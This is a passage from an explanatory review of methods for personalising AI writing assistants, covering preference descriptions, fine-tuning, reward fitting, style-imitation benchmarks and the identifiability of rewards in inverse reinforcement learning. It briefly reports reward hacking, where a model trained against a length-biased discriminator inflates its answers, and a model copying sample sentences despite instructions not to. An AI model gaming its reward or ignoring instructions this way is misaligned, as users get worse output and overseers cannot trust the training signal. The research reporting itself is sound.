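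Other recent work uses far more than a handful of examples per person. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of 30 living authors, which took 583 times as many tokens on average as prompting. *InterviewSim* (2026) describes separate LoRA add-ons for 100 people, each trained on about 1,375 questions and answers from interviews. Compared with putting 100 examples in the prompt, the add-ons raised similarity to the person's personality from 74.8% to 77.8%, but they also raised the rate of contradicting what the person had said from 13.8% to 16.6%. Even with that many examples, an 8-billion-parameter model learned more about how people talk than about what they know. An assistant fine-tuned on Ana's emails might match her tone but still get her manager's name wrong.

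### Writing the preference down

A system can keep a short description of a preference, such as "prefers short, direct emails", instead of storing the examples or changing the model's weights. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that writes such descriptions from edits. When a user changes a draft substantially, CIPHER has a language model describe a preference that would explain the change. It stores the description with a numerical summary of the task. For a new task, it retrieves the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier tasks, merges them into one and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then barely edits the draft, CIPHER stores the merged description for the new task.

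The method assumes that a person wants similar things in similar circumstances, and that the summaries show which circumstances are similar. It could handle Maria's condolence note correctly if Ana had already edited a personal letter. If the assistant had seen only her reminder to Sam, that would be the most similar task on record, however different it was, and CIPHER would retrieve "short, direct" for the note.

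Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with GPT-4 in the role of the user. The user wanted different styles for texts from different sources, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful story for news articles. The assistant saw the text but not its source. In its best versions, CIPHER reduced the number of tokens the user had to change by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Putting the user's past edits in the prompt instead gave a 20% reduction for summaries and almost none for emails.

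Using a single description of a person's preferences in all circumstances led to 20% to 35% more editing of summaries than no learning at all. A preference that is right for one kind of text can be worse than none when the assistant applies it to every kind.

CIPHER's descriptions were often wrong. The team checked whether each one was closer to the user's true preference for that source than to the preferences for other sources. In the versions that saved the most editing, 48% of descriptions for summaries and 36% for emails passed, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing. An assistant given the true preferences reduced editing by 86% for summaries and 94% for emails. In a check with seven people, CIPHER's summaries beat those from the prompt with past edits in 73% of 15 comparisons.

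Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, thought CIPHER settled on a description too quickly. Their method, PROSE, has the model write a text that follows its description, compare it with the user's own text and revise the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts and drops any that the user's other texts don't support. This removed both vague parts, like "be concise and direct", and parts that fitted a single text too closely.

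In the main test, GPT-4o simulated the user, and a judge scored how well each output followed the user's preferences, from −2 to 2. CIPHER scored 0.14 and PROSE 1.07, but putting the user's texts in the prompt scored 1.37. Using the texts did best when the preference was about form, such as writing in the style of a tweet. PROSE tended to split this kind of preference into separate features, like using emojis and one or two hashtags, and miss the overall form. PROSE did best on tone, with preferences like "be sharply critical".

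#### Training the model that writes the description

CIPHER and PROSE rely on whatever a general language model infers from the examples. In POPI, Chen and colleagues instead train a model to write useful summaries of a user's preferences. The model reads a few of the user's preference pairs and writes eight candidate summaries. A second, frozen model then receives each summary with another request from the same user, for which the preferred answer is known. A summary gets a higher reward if it shifts the second model's probabilities further towards that answer, as measured by the DPO loss. Reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to write summaries that get high rewards.

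POPI's summaries shrank during training even though nothing in the reward favoured short ones. For the science explanations, they fell from an average of 536 tokens to 53. The summary for a simulated child user included "child-centric language and simple definitions". Answers based on the trained summaries won 64% of comparisons with answers from an assistant that knew nothing about the user. Answers based on untrained summaries won 47%, and untrained summaries of about the same length as POPI's did no better, so the gain came from content rather than length. With POPI's summaries, the win rate was 81% on media reviews but only 55% on role play.

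Because the summary is ordinary text, any language model can use it. Chen and colleagues gave the summaries to eight models that were not used in the training. These models' answers won an average of 80% of comparisons on reviews, 71% on science explanations and 53% on role play. On science explanations, though, Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better with the original preference pairs than with the summary, and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better. A stronger model may be able to use details that the summary leaves out.

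POPI writes one summary per person and assumes that what the person wants changes little from request to request. Writing a new summary for each request brought little improvement in the paper's tests. But most of the simulated users in those tests had a fixed trait, such as a level of education, whereas Ana's wishes change with the recipient.

### Fitting a reward function

DITTO and DPO hide the reward function inside the weights of a language model. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, put it in the open with a method called PARED. They describe every answer by eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of several topics in the text, and its length. A simple statistical model, the discriminator, then learns to tell the demonstrations from the language model's own answers by these features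 alone:

D = σ(w · P + b) and reward = log D

P lists the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair of features. w contains a weight for each of these terms, and b is a constant. D is the estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration, so answers that resemble the demonstrations get a higher reward. The products let the effect of one feature depend on another. With a product of topic and length, for example, the system could favour short emails about reports and longer ones about a death, if Ana's examples included both.

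A system can use the reward to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model. During training, the model gradually stops producing the answers that once stood out from the demonstrations, so PARED keeps refitting the discriminator on the model's latest answers.

GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for two audiences, adults and children. After ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 of them, a small Qwen model beat the original model in 79% of comparisons. Training with PARED afterwards raised this to 86%, compared with 82% for DPO. With 500 demonstrations, the win rate was 58% after fine-tuning and 66% after adding PARED. On a Gemma model, the win rate was 50% with fine-tuning, 62% with PARED, and 76% with directly rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness.

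Ana can't be expected to provide 500 emails, and four would be too few for PARED. Its eight features, their squares and their pairwise products require 44 weights. Many combinations of those weights would separate Ana's four emails from the assistant's drafts but score the next email differently. To use PARED for one person, a developer would need far fewer features, or a prior over the weights, estimated from other people's data.

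The method's main attraction is that a developer can see what the reward favours. When the team fitted the discriminator only once, its weights showed that longer answers scored higher for both audiences. The language model learned to write longer answers, and their average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's answers as more typical of the demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. The model's win rate was 58%, compared with 86% when the team kept refitting the discriminator. Removing length from the features also solved the problem, giving a win rate of 84% without refitting.

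Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, handle the same problem by going back to the person. They build a reward model from a small number of expert judgements and train the language model against it until the language model starts to exploit its errors. They then collect new judgements and update the reward model. In creative writing, reward models that used the judgements as examples in a prompt recovered up to 35% of the performance with a fiftieth of the expert's input. Fine-tuned reward models recovered 80% with as little as a twentieth, and all of it with a third. Unlike PARED's refitting, collecting new judgements can add information about what the person wants, but it takes more of the person's time.

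### Reading and correcting what a system has learned

These experiments used different users, models and judges, so we can't use their win rates to rank the four routes. The routes differ more clearly in what someone like Ana could find out about what her assistant had learned, and in what she could do about a mistake.

| Route | What it stores | What a person can read | How a person can correct it |
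|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | The examples | The examples, but not what the model makes of them | Add, remove or replace examples |
| Fine-tuning | Changes to the weights | Nothing useful | Train again on better examples, or switch the add-on off |
| Written description | A few phrases, sometimes tied to circumstances | The description | Edit the words |
| Explicit reward | A weight for each named feature | The features and their weights | Change the features or refit the weights |

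A written description is the easiest to correct. If Ana read "prefers short, direct emails" in her settings, she could add "when chasing colleagues" in a few seconds. With few-shot prompting, she would have to find an example that shows the same thing, and with fine-tuning she would also have to wait for the model to be retrained. Developers can read reward weights, but few office workers would know how to adjust a weight of 2.57 on length.

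A person who can read a description may still be unable to predict what a model will do with it. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted the parts of PROSE's descriptions by length, performance fell by 11%, although a person would have thought both lists meant the same thing. Gao and colleagues designed CIPHER so that users could view and change its descriptions, but in their human evaluations people only judged and edited the summaries. It is therefore still largely unknown how well people can repair a system by editing its description of them.

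Descriptions also leave out whatever the model that wrote them didn't notice or couldn't put into words. Ana may have a feel for when a sentence is too smooth, or a rhythm that colleagues recognise but can't name. Her emails contain it, so few-shot prompting and fine-tuning might pick it up. An explicit reward is narrower still, because a developer chose the features before Ana wrote anything. If none of them measures rhythm, the system can't learn hers from any number of examples.

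The tests of CIPHER and PROSE could hardly have revealed this loss. Their simulated users were language models acting on written preferences, so everything they wanted was already in words. The choice of judge can also make the loss harder to detect. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) found that written profiles beat sample posts when a language model checked for traits it had extracted from the author's posts, but not on a separate measure of authorship.

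A developer can use both a description and examples. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues put both PROSE's description and the user's texts in the prompt, the score rose to 1.49, from 1.37 for the texts alone. The 16 people in their human evaluation preferred the combination to the texts alone in 69% of comparisons. The description used about a tenth as many tokens as the examples, and the user could correct it.

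## How closely does the output match the person?

Many of the scores for DITTO, CIPHER and PROSE came from language models that acted as judges or users. A researcher can use several other measures to test whether an assistant writes like Ana, and the result often depends on which measure they choose.

### What each measure detects

A language model can judge whether a new text matches an author's style by comparing it with some of the author's real texts. This method is cheap to run and the model can explain its verdict, but its description of the author's style may change from one run to the next. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, had a model write five yes-or-no questions about a blogger's style, based on the blogger's posts. When the model repeated this for the same blogger, the overlap between the lists averaged only 0.22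 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Authorship attribution picks the most likely writer from a list of candidates. A classifier trained on emails from 150 people might pick Ana for a new one, but perhaps only because she is the one who keeps asking about reports. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) that content can reveal an author. Without a list of candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of the 34 short stories by the writers it knew best. After Gemini 4 Argon rewrote the stories to disguise each author's style, Claude still identified the writers of 27.5 on average.

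Authorship verification estimates whether the same person wrote two texts, so it doesn't need a list of candidate authors. It too can wrongly match texts because they share a subject. Researchers usually test imitation by asking a model for its own version of something the author wrote, so the two texts share a subject and the result may overstate how closely the model matches the author's style.

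A style embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts by the same person end up close together. One widely used model, LUAR, learned to do this from millions of Reddit posts. Researchers compare two texts by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The formula multiplies the lists position by position, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. To interpret a score of 0.5, a researcher needs to compare it with the scores for two texts by the same person and for two texts by different people. A model can raise its score by copying the author's sentences.

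An AI-text detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. But a detector has no information about Ana, so an email can pass as human and still sound like somebody else.

### Five samples from everyday writers

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used most of these measures on 400 ordinary writers: 150 email writers, 50 news writers, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. The researchers held back some of each person's texts and had GPT-4.1 summarise their content. Six models then wrote versions of these texts from the summaries and five randomly chosen samples of the person's writing, producing over 40,000 texts each. Four of the models also wrote versions without any samples.

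The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators. Attribution counts as correct if the real author is among the classifier's top five guesses. Verification is the share of the model's texts that the verifier attributed to the same person as the real text. For people's own texts, it is the verifier's accuracy, so the two verification figures are only roughly comparable.

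| Genre | Attribution: no samples | Five samples | Author's own texts | Verification: no samples | Five samples | Author's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Email | 29% | 60% | 80% | 86% | 96% | 89% |
| Forums | 19% | 36% | 90% | 53% | 66% | 88% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% | 10% | 21% | 91% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured writing like news and email but struggle with informal writing. The claim about structured writing needs more caution, because the verifier accepted 94% of news articles from a model that had been given no samples of the journalist's work, so it can't have been measuring personal style. Journalists tend to cover their own subjects, and a summary of the article probably contains most of the information the verifier and the classifier need to link it to its author.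 The rise in email attribution from 29% without samples to 60% with them is better evidence of imitation, because both sets of emails came from the same summaries.

GPTZero, an AI-text detector, classified 54% of Gemini's emails as human-written when Gemini was given five samples, and about 20% of its texts in the other genres. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17% for email and under 1% for the other genres. The team suspects that GPTZero is better at detecting text from OpenAI's models. If so, the gap is weak evidence about which model writes more like a person.

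Scores changed very little when the models had ten samples instead of two. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse. For email, it fell from 69% to 36% in a smaller test on three models. The team's explanation is that samples on one topic show less of the range of a person's style.

That smaller test also included a measure based on explicit features, such as categories of words and patterns of syntax. It checks whether a text is closer to its supposed author's usual profile than to anyone else's. The models' blog posts passed 83% of the time, compared with 82% for real posts in the main test. The verifier accepted only 19% of the same generated posts. A researcher who used just one of these measures would have concluded either that the models matched real posts or that they mostly failed.

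### When the measures disagree

Sawant studied this kind of disagreement using 50 bloggers. Qwen 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote 1,000 posts from neutral summaries, using four methods. Depending on the method, the model received no information about the blogger, five sample posts, a written profile of the blogger's style, or sample posts together with style statistics and other people's posts that it should avoid sounding like. The last two rows of the table show how real posts scored.

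| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR similarity | Style traits present | Judged to be the same author | Function-word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with nothing about the blogger | 0.484 | 38% | 22% | 0.741 |
| Model with five sample posts | 0.508 | 43% | 31% | 0.749 |
| Model with a written profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% | 0.761 |
| Model with samples and contrasts | 0.494 | 45% | 36% | 0.752 |
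| The blogger's own posts | 0.756 | 43% | 30% | 0.742 |
| Another blogger's posts | 0.626 | 39% | 7% | 0.695 |

A language-model judge produced the second column by checking the five yes-or-no traits and the third by comparing whole texts. The last column compares how often texts use function words, which are common words like "the" and "of". Across the 1,000 posts, LUAR, the trait check and the function-word measure were almost unrelated to each other, with correlations below 0.07.

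The rows for real posts show which measures to distrust. Posts written from the profile scored higher on traits than the blogger's own posts. Both the profile and the trait list come from a language model asked to describe the blogger's style, so the profile already contained more or less the traits being scored. The judge also accepted posts from the method with contrasts more often than the blogger's own. A model with no information about the blogger scored about as well on function words as the blogger did.

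Only LUAR passed the validation tests. Given five posts at a time, it scored a pair by the same blogger above a pair by different bloggers 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With single posts, it did so 76% of the time. All four methods failed when measured with LUAR, because their posts resembled the target blogger's posts less than a different blogger's posts did. The result was the same when another model, GLM-4, wrote the posts.

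Sawant argues that LUAR doesn't simply give machine text low scores, because it could distinguish posts imitating one blogger from posts imitating another when it compared generated posts. So the model did adapt to each blogger. But generated posts for two different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.858, well above the 0.756 for real posts by one person. The model's own style had more effect than the imitation, which probably lowers the scores in every comparison with human text. The low scores are good evidence that the model still wrote in its own style, but weaker evidence that a reader would find a stranger's post more convincing, since no human readers took part.

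The wording of the request can also distort results. When Sawant used the first sentence of the real post as the prompt instead of a neutral summary, the judge accepted 50% of the posts written without any information about the blogger, up from 22%. *PersonalBench*, the longer account of this work, reports that five sample posts improved the trait scores when the prompt was a neutral summary but appeared to worsen them when it was the real first sentence.

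### Newer models, and one that copied

Those models are now old. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models that were current at the start of 2026. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They gave each model three reviews by one person, totaling about 2,100 words, and asked it to imitate that person in a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its LUAR distance from the samples was below the cut-off that best separates one real author from another. Any two reviews by the same chosen reviewer were also within that cut-off.

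GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but its reviews reused 743 sentences from the samples word for word. When the prompt told it not to copy, it still reused 690. The reviewers also repeat themselves, but Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 identical sentences when they compared one half of each person's reviews with the other half.

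Some repetition is part of a person's style. If Ana always signs off with "Thanks", an assistant should do the same. Most of the other models in this test reused fewer of the reviewers' favorite phrases than the reviewers did. A style embedding can't distinguish an assistant that has learned a person's habits from one that copies old sentences, so researchers need to check for copying separately.

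The same study also found that, for five of the six models, reviewers were easier to imitate when their samples resembled one another more closely. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

In a later test, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, but no writing samples, and asked for two comments in each user's style. Opus 5.5 then tried to name the user being imitated in each comment. It named the right user from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, but for none of the 149 that it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. Because Opus 5.5 both wrote and judged the imitations, the successes could be caricatures that only it would recognise. Still, they suggest that the model can use what it learned about a person in training. Ana's emails are private, so she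 would be in the second group.

### Training on an author's books

The strongest evidence that models can match a person's style comes from imitations of writers who have published a great deal. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts programmes. The writers imitated 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. The instructions for each passage contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and details of what the passage should be about. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

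In the second part, as in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and trained the model to write each one from a description of its content. They left out the original passages that the test was based on.

The 28 writers and 516 other college-educated readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When they judged style, they also saw the real author's passage. The table shows how often they chose the AI's version.

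| Readers and question | AI with instructions and excerpts | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than percentages. For the trained writers' judgements of style, the ratio is 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the AI divided by the odds of choosing the human, which equals the square of the odds of choosing the AI. It corresponds to the AI being chosen 74% of the time. The first column of percentages comes from the same conversion.

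The fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and the lead was statistically significant for 26. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The researchers checked for passages copied from the books and found none.

This comparison shows that a model can capture an individual style well enough to convince expert readers, which none of the tests with three or five samples came close to showing. But the fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author had published, while the human imitators had 20 excerpts to work from, so the result doesn't show that a skilled imitator who had read all the books would have lost. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o writes as well as Margaret Atwood, because the human passages were imitations too.

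Success had no clear relationship with the size of an author's collected works. But at the price the team assumed, even the cheapest training run processed nearly a million tokens, so this result is no evidence about someone with four emails. In *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), an interview published by the University of Michigan School of Information, Dhillon attributes the model's failure to match Tony Tulathimutte's style partly to his having written fewer books, and partly to abrupt changes of tone and humour that a model tends to soften. The first explanation is plausible but fits poorly with the lack of any general effect of size.

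The books study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the extra text, since the fine-tuned models differed in both. DITTO won with only seven texts per writer, which suggests that changing the weights helps even when examples are scarce.

Whether an imitation succeeds also depends on who reads it. When the models had only the instructions and excerpts, trained writers clearly preferred the human imitators' work, but other readers judged the models' work to be just as good. An imitation of Ana that fails a LUAR test might still satisfy Sam.

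### Sounding like Ana and saying what she means

Suppose that an assistant passes every one of these tests, and Ana's colleagues can't tell its emails from hers. It could still send this one:

> Sam, the report is ready for Friday. Ana

The email has the same eight words as Ana's, so it would get a perfect score on any measure that only counts words. But Ana was asking whether the report was ready, and this email tells Sam that it is. Wang and colleagues used a measure of similarity in meaning to check that the models' texts matched the content of the originals. A check like that catches an email about the wrong subject, but it could easily miss a question that has become a statement.

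Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In Claude Haiku's version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which contradicts the student's conclusion.

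Resemblance is also the wrong target when a person wants to write differently from how they have before. All these measures treat Ana's past writing as the ideal, including emails she sent in a hurry or in a bad temper. She may have got an assistant because she wants to write better than that. Dhillon similarly distinguishes good writing from a particular author's voice, and the trained writers' choices support the distinction. They preferred the fine-tuned models 74% of the time on style but only 58% on quality.

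A person's voice also changes with the occasion. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) gives the example of an email and a cover letter, and warns that systems can apply an extracted style too rigidly. The curt condolence note would score higher than the warm one on resemblance to Ana's email to Sam.

Researchers can ask people directly. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) asked participants whether an AI's draft had already sounded enough like them. Automatic scores are a poor substitute. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, 30 people rated how well AI summaries suited a given audience and then edited them. The similarity between the summary and the edited version had a correlation of only 0.37 with the ratings, so it accounted for about 14% of their variation.

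## Would more examples settle what the person wants?

Leo drives to work every morning. He can take a coastal road with sea views and no toll, or a toll motorway that runs past warehouses. He always takes the coastal road. A navigation app that learns from his trips could infer either that he likes the sea or that he wants to avoid tolls.

His hundredth trip doesn't help us tell which of the two intents he has. The coastal road is the better choice under both, so each trip is equally likely under either, and by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at their prior value.

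Then Leo moves to a town where the scenic road has a toll and the dull road is free. Suppose he cares only about seeing the sea or only about avoiding tolls, whichever he cares about is worth 2 points to him, and he is noisily rational with λ at 1. He takes the scenic road 88% of the time if he likes the sea and 12% of the time if he avoids tolls. One trip in the new town shifts the odds between these two explanations by a factor of more than 7, which no number of trips on the old map could do.

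Leo might also care about both the view and the toll. Let s be what the view is worth to him and t what avoiding a toll is worth. On the old map the coastal road is ahead by s + t, and in the new town the scenic road is ahead by s − t. If Leo took the coastal road 95% of the time, s + t is about 3. That fits s = 3 and t = 0, s = 0 and t = 3, or even s = 5 and t = −2, which would mean he prefers paying tolls. If he now takes the scenic road 73% of the time, s − t is about 1, so s is about 2 and t is about 1.

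### What perfectly rational behaviour leaves open

Theorists usually study this problem by assuming unlimited data, so that the learner knows exactly what the person does in every situation. If what the person wants is still ambiguous then, more examples of the same kind can't settle it.

Ng and Russell began with a perfectly rational person. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour the best possible. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as:

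(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^−1 R ≥ 0 for every action a

R lists the reward for each state, and the policy π is what the person does in each state. P_π contains the chances of moving from one state to another under that policy, P_a contains the chances if the person takes action a instead, and I is the identity matrix. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)^−1 adds up the discounted future rewards from each state. The condition therefore requires the person's own action in every state to lead to a future at least as good as any other action would.

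If R is constant, for example zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour. If nothing matters to Leo, the coastal road is as good as any other, so even complete knowledge of his driving can't rule out that he doesn't care where he goes. Ng and Russell chose, from the reward functions that fit, one that makes the person's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin and gives most states no reward. This is a sensible way to choose, but the data don't support that reward function any better than the others that fit.

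Amin and Singh separate this problem from two harmless ones. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what a rational agent does, just as counting in cents instead of dollars wouldn't. A learner therefore loses nothing by being unable to tell such reward functions apart. But reward functions that really differ can recommend the same behaviour in the one environment where the learner watched, as with Leo's sea and tolls. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, because a learner who can choose the environment can remove it.

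In one illustration, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through it when doing so makes the path no longer. Rearranging the walls shows that it does want y. Another maze shows how much, since the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than four.

They prove that an experimenter with complete control over the consequences of actions would need few experiments. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each experiment. For each of the other states, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If it accepts a 60% chance of the best state but refuses a 50% chance, the value of the state it is in lies between 50% and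 60% of the way from worst to best. Each further gamble halves that range, and one experiment can test every state at once. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, this takes about 20 experiments.

Nobody can rearrange Leo's world so freely. Amin and Singh also considered a more limited experimenter, who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tested 100 random mazes one at a time, and even the best maze left an average error of more than 5 points on the square the learner misjudged most. For an experimenter who can use several mazes, they prove that always choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions is nearly as efficient as the best possible plan.

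### What a person's mistakes reveal

A perfectly rational Leo would take the coastal road every time whether he preferred it slightly or strongly. A noisily rational Leo sometimes takes the motorway, and how often he does so shows how much he prefers the coast. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what a learner can recover from these frequencies. They prove that all the reward functions that fit have this form:

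f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s')

f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and π(a | s) is how often the person takes it. T(s' | s, a) is the chance that this leads to situation s', and Σ adds up the possibilities. The last ingredient, v(s), is how much the person expects to gain overall from situation s onwards. Behaviour places no restriction on v. A learner can choose any values for it, and the formula will supply a reward function that produces exactly the behaviour it has seen.

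Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. Suppose Leo passes ten junctions with three roads each, so there are 30 rewards to find. At each junction, the percentages of times he takes each road add up to 100, so the third follows from the other two. His behaviour therefore gives only 20 independent numbers, and ten of the rewards, one at each junction, could still take any value.

These free numbers let reward move between an action and whatever comes after it. Suppose there is a café on the coastal road, γ is 0.9, and the motorway is worth 7 points. Stopping at the café might be worth 10 points to Leo, which count for 9 when he sets out because the café comes one step later. Or the café might be worth nothing to him and the drive itself 9. His behaviour would be the same in both cases. But if the café moved to the motorway, he would take the motorway in the first case and the coastal road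 in the second.

A change in patience would also separate them. With γ at 0.5, the café counts for only 5 points when Leo sets out, so he would usually take the motorway if he had been driving for the coffee and the coast if he had been driving for the road. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, generally determines the reward function up to a constant, provided the person's actions have varied enough effects. It isn't easy to observe the same person with two discount factors, since people can't change their patience on request. The proof also allows for two people, but only if they have the same reward function. A second environment is usually more realistic.

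How different the two environments are also matters. Cao and colleagues point out that if the environments are too alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can turn into large errors in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference as an angle between the mathematical spaces that describe how actions work in each environment. The larger this angle, the better the recovered reward works in a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this result to choose environments. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that with only one environment, the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is".

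### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Leo's app may never need to determine whether he likes the sea. If it only has to choose between the same two roads every morning, it will choose the coastal road under either explanation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a test for whether this kind of ambiguity matters. For each kind of data, it identifies which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged. The ambiguity is harmless if none of those changes affects the task the reward function will be used for.

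One such change, known as potential shaping, moves reward earlier or later, as with the café and the road. Another shifts reward between chance outcomes without changing the average. Suppose the coast is foggy half the time and Leo can't find out before he leaves. He might value a clear drive at 6 points and a foggy one at 2, an average of 4. He would behave the same way if he valued a clear drive at −10 and a foggy one at 18, because the average is still 4.

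| What the learner observes, without limit | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational behaviour | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every situation |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and shifts between chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping that moves every episode's total by the same amount, and changes to situations that can't arise |
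| Noisy comparisons of episodes and parts of episodes | Changes to impossible events only |
| Error-free comparisons of episodes and parts of episodes | Changes to impossible events, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and sometimes other changes that preserve the order |

In the last two rows, comparisons with mistakes reveal more than comparisons without any, which may seem backwards. Again, the frequency of mistakes shows how strong a preference is, whereas a person who never errs reveals only the order of their preferences. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on the person judging the same pair many times, which a user who edits each email once does not do.

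They find that most kinds of data are enough to work out the best behaviour in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they show only which outcome is better, and choosing well under uncertainty requires knowing how much better it is. Combining two kinds of data can fill gaps in each, but within a single environment most kinds have much the same gaps.

The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the motorway is now worth 3 points, and a change in the climate makes the coast foggy 90% of the time. The Leo who likes clear views now gets an average of 2.4 points from the coastal road and should switch to the motorway, while the Leo who loves fog gets 15.2 and should stay. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any value, some reward function that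 fits the old data gives the action that value in the new environment.

The proof relies on reward functions that depend on both an action and its outcome. It also treats the fog lover as a serious possibility, which most people wouldn't. A reasonable prior makes him very unlikely, but the data provide no evidence against him.

### What if the person isn't rational?

Everything so far assumes that Leo more or less pursues what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The learner has to work out both R and p from the behaviour alone.

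Leo's driving then has several possible explanations, some of them strange. He may love the sea and plan his route well. He may hate the sea and always choose the road he likes least. In that case his reward function is −R, and his planner minimises reward instead of maximising it. Or he may want nothing and drive along the coast out of fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

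Watching Leo in a new town wouldn't settle what he wants. If he chooses the scenic toll road there, he could love the sea, or he could hate it and have a perverse planner. A list of habits that covers the new town could also explain his choice. Amin and Singh's experiments don't help either, because the planner can account for whatever a person does in every environment.

The mistake could be serious, since an app that wrongly decided Leo hates the sea would try to help him by keeping him away from the coast. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that a machine with no assumptions about the planner can't even rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest loss possible.

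#### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue as follows:

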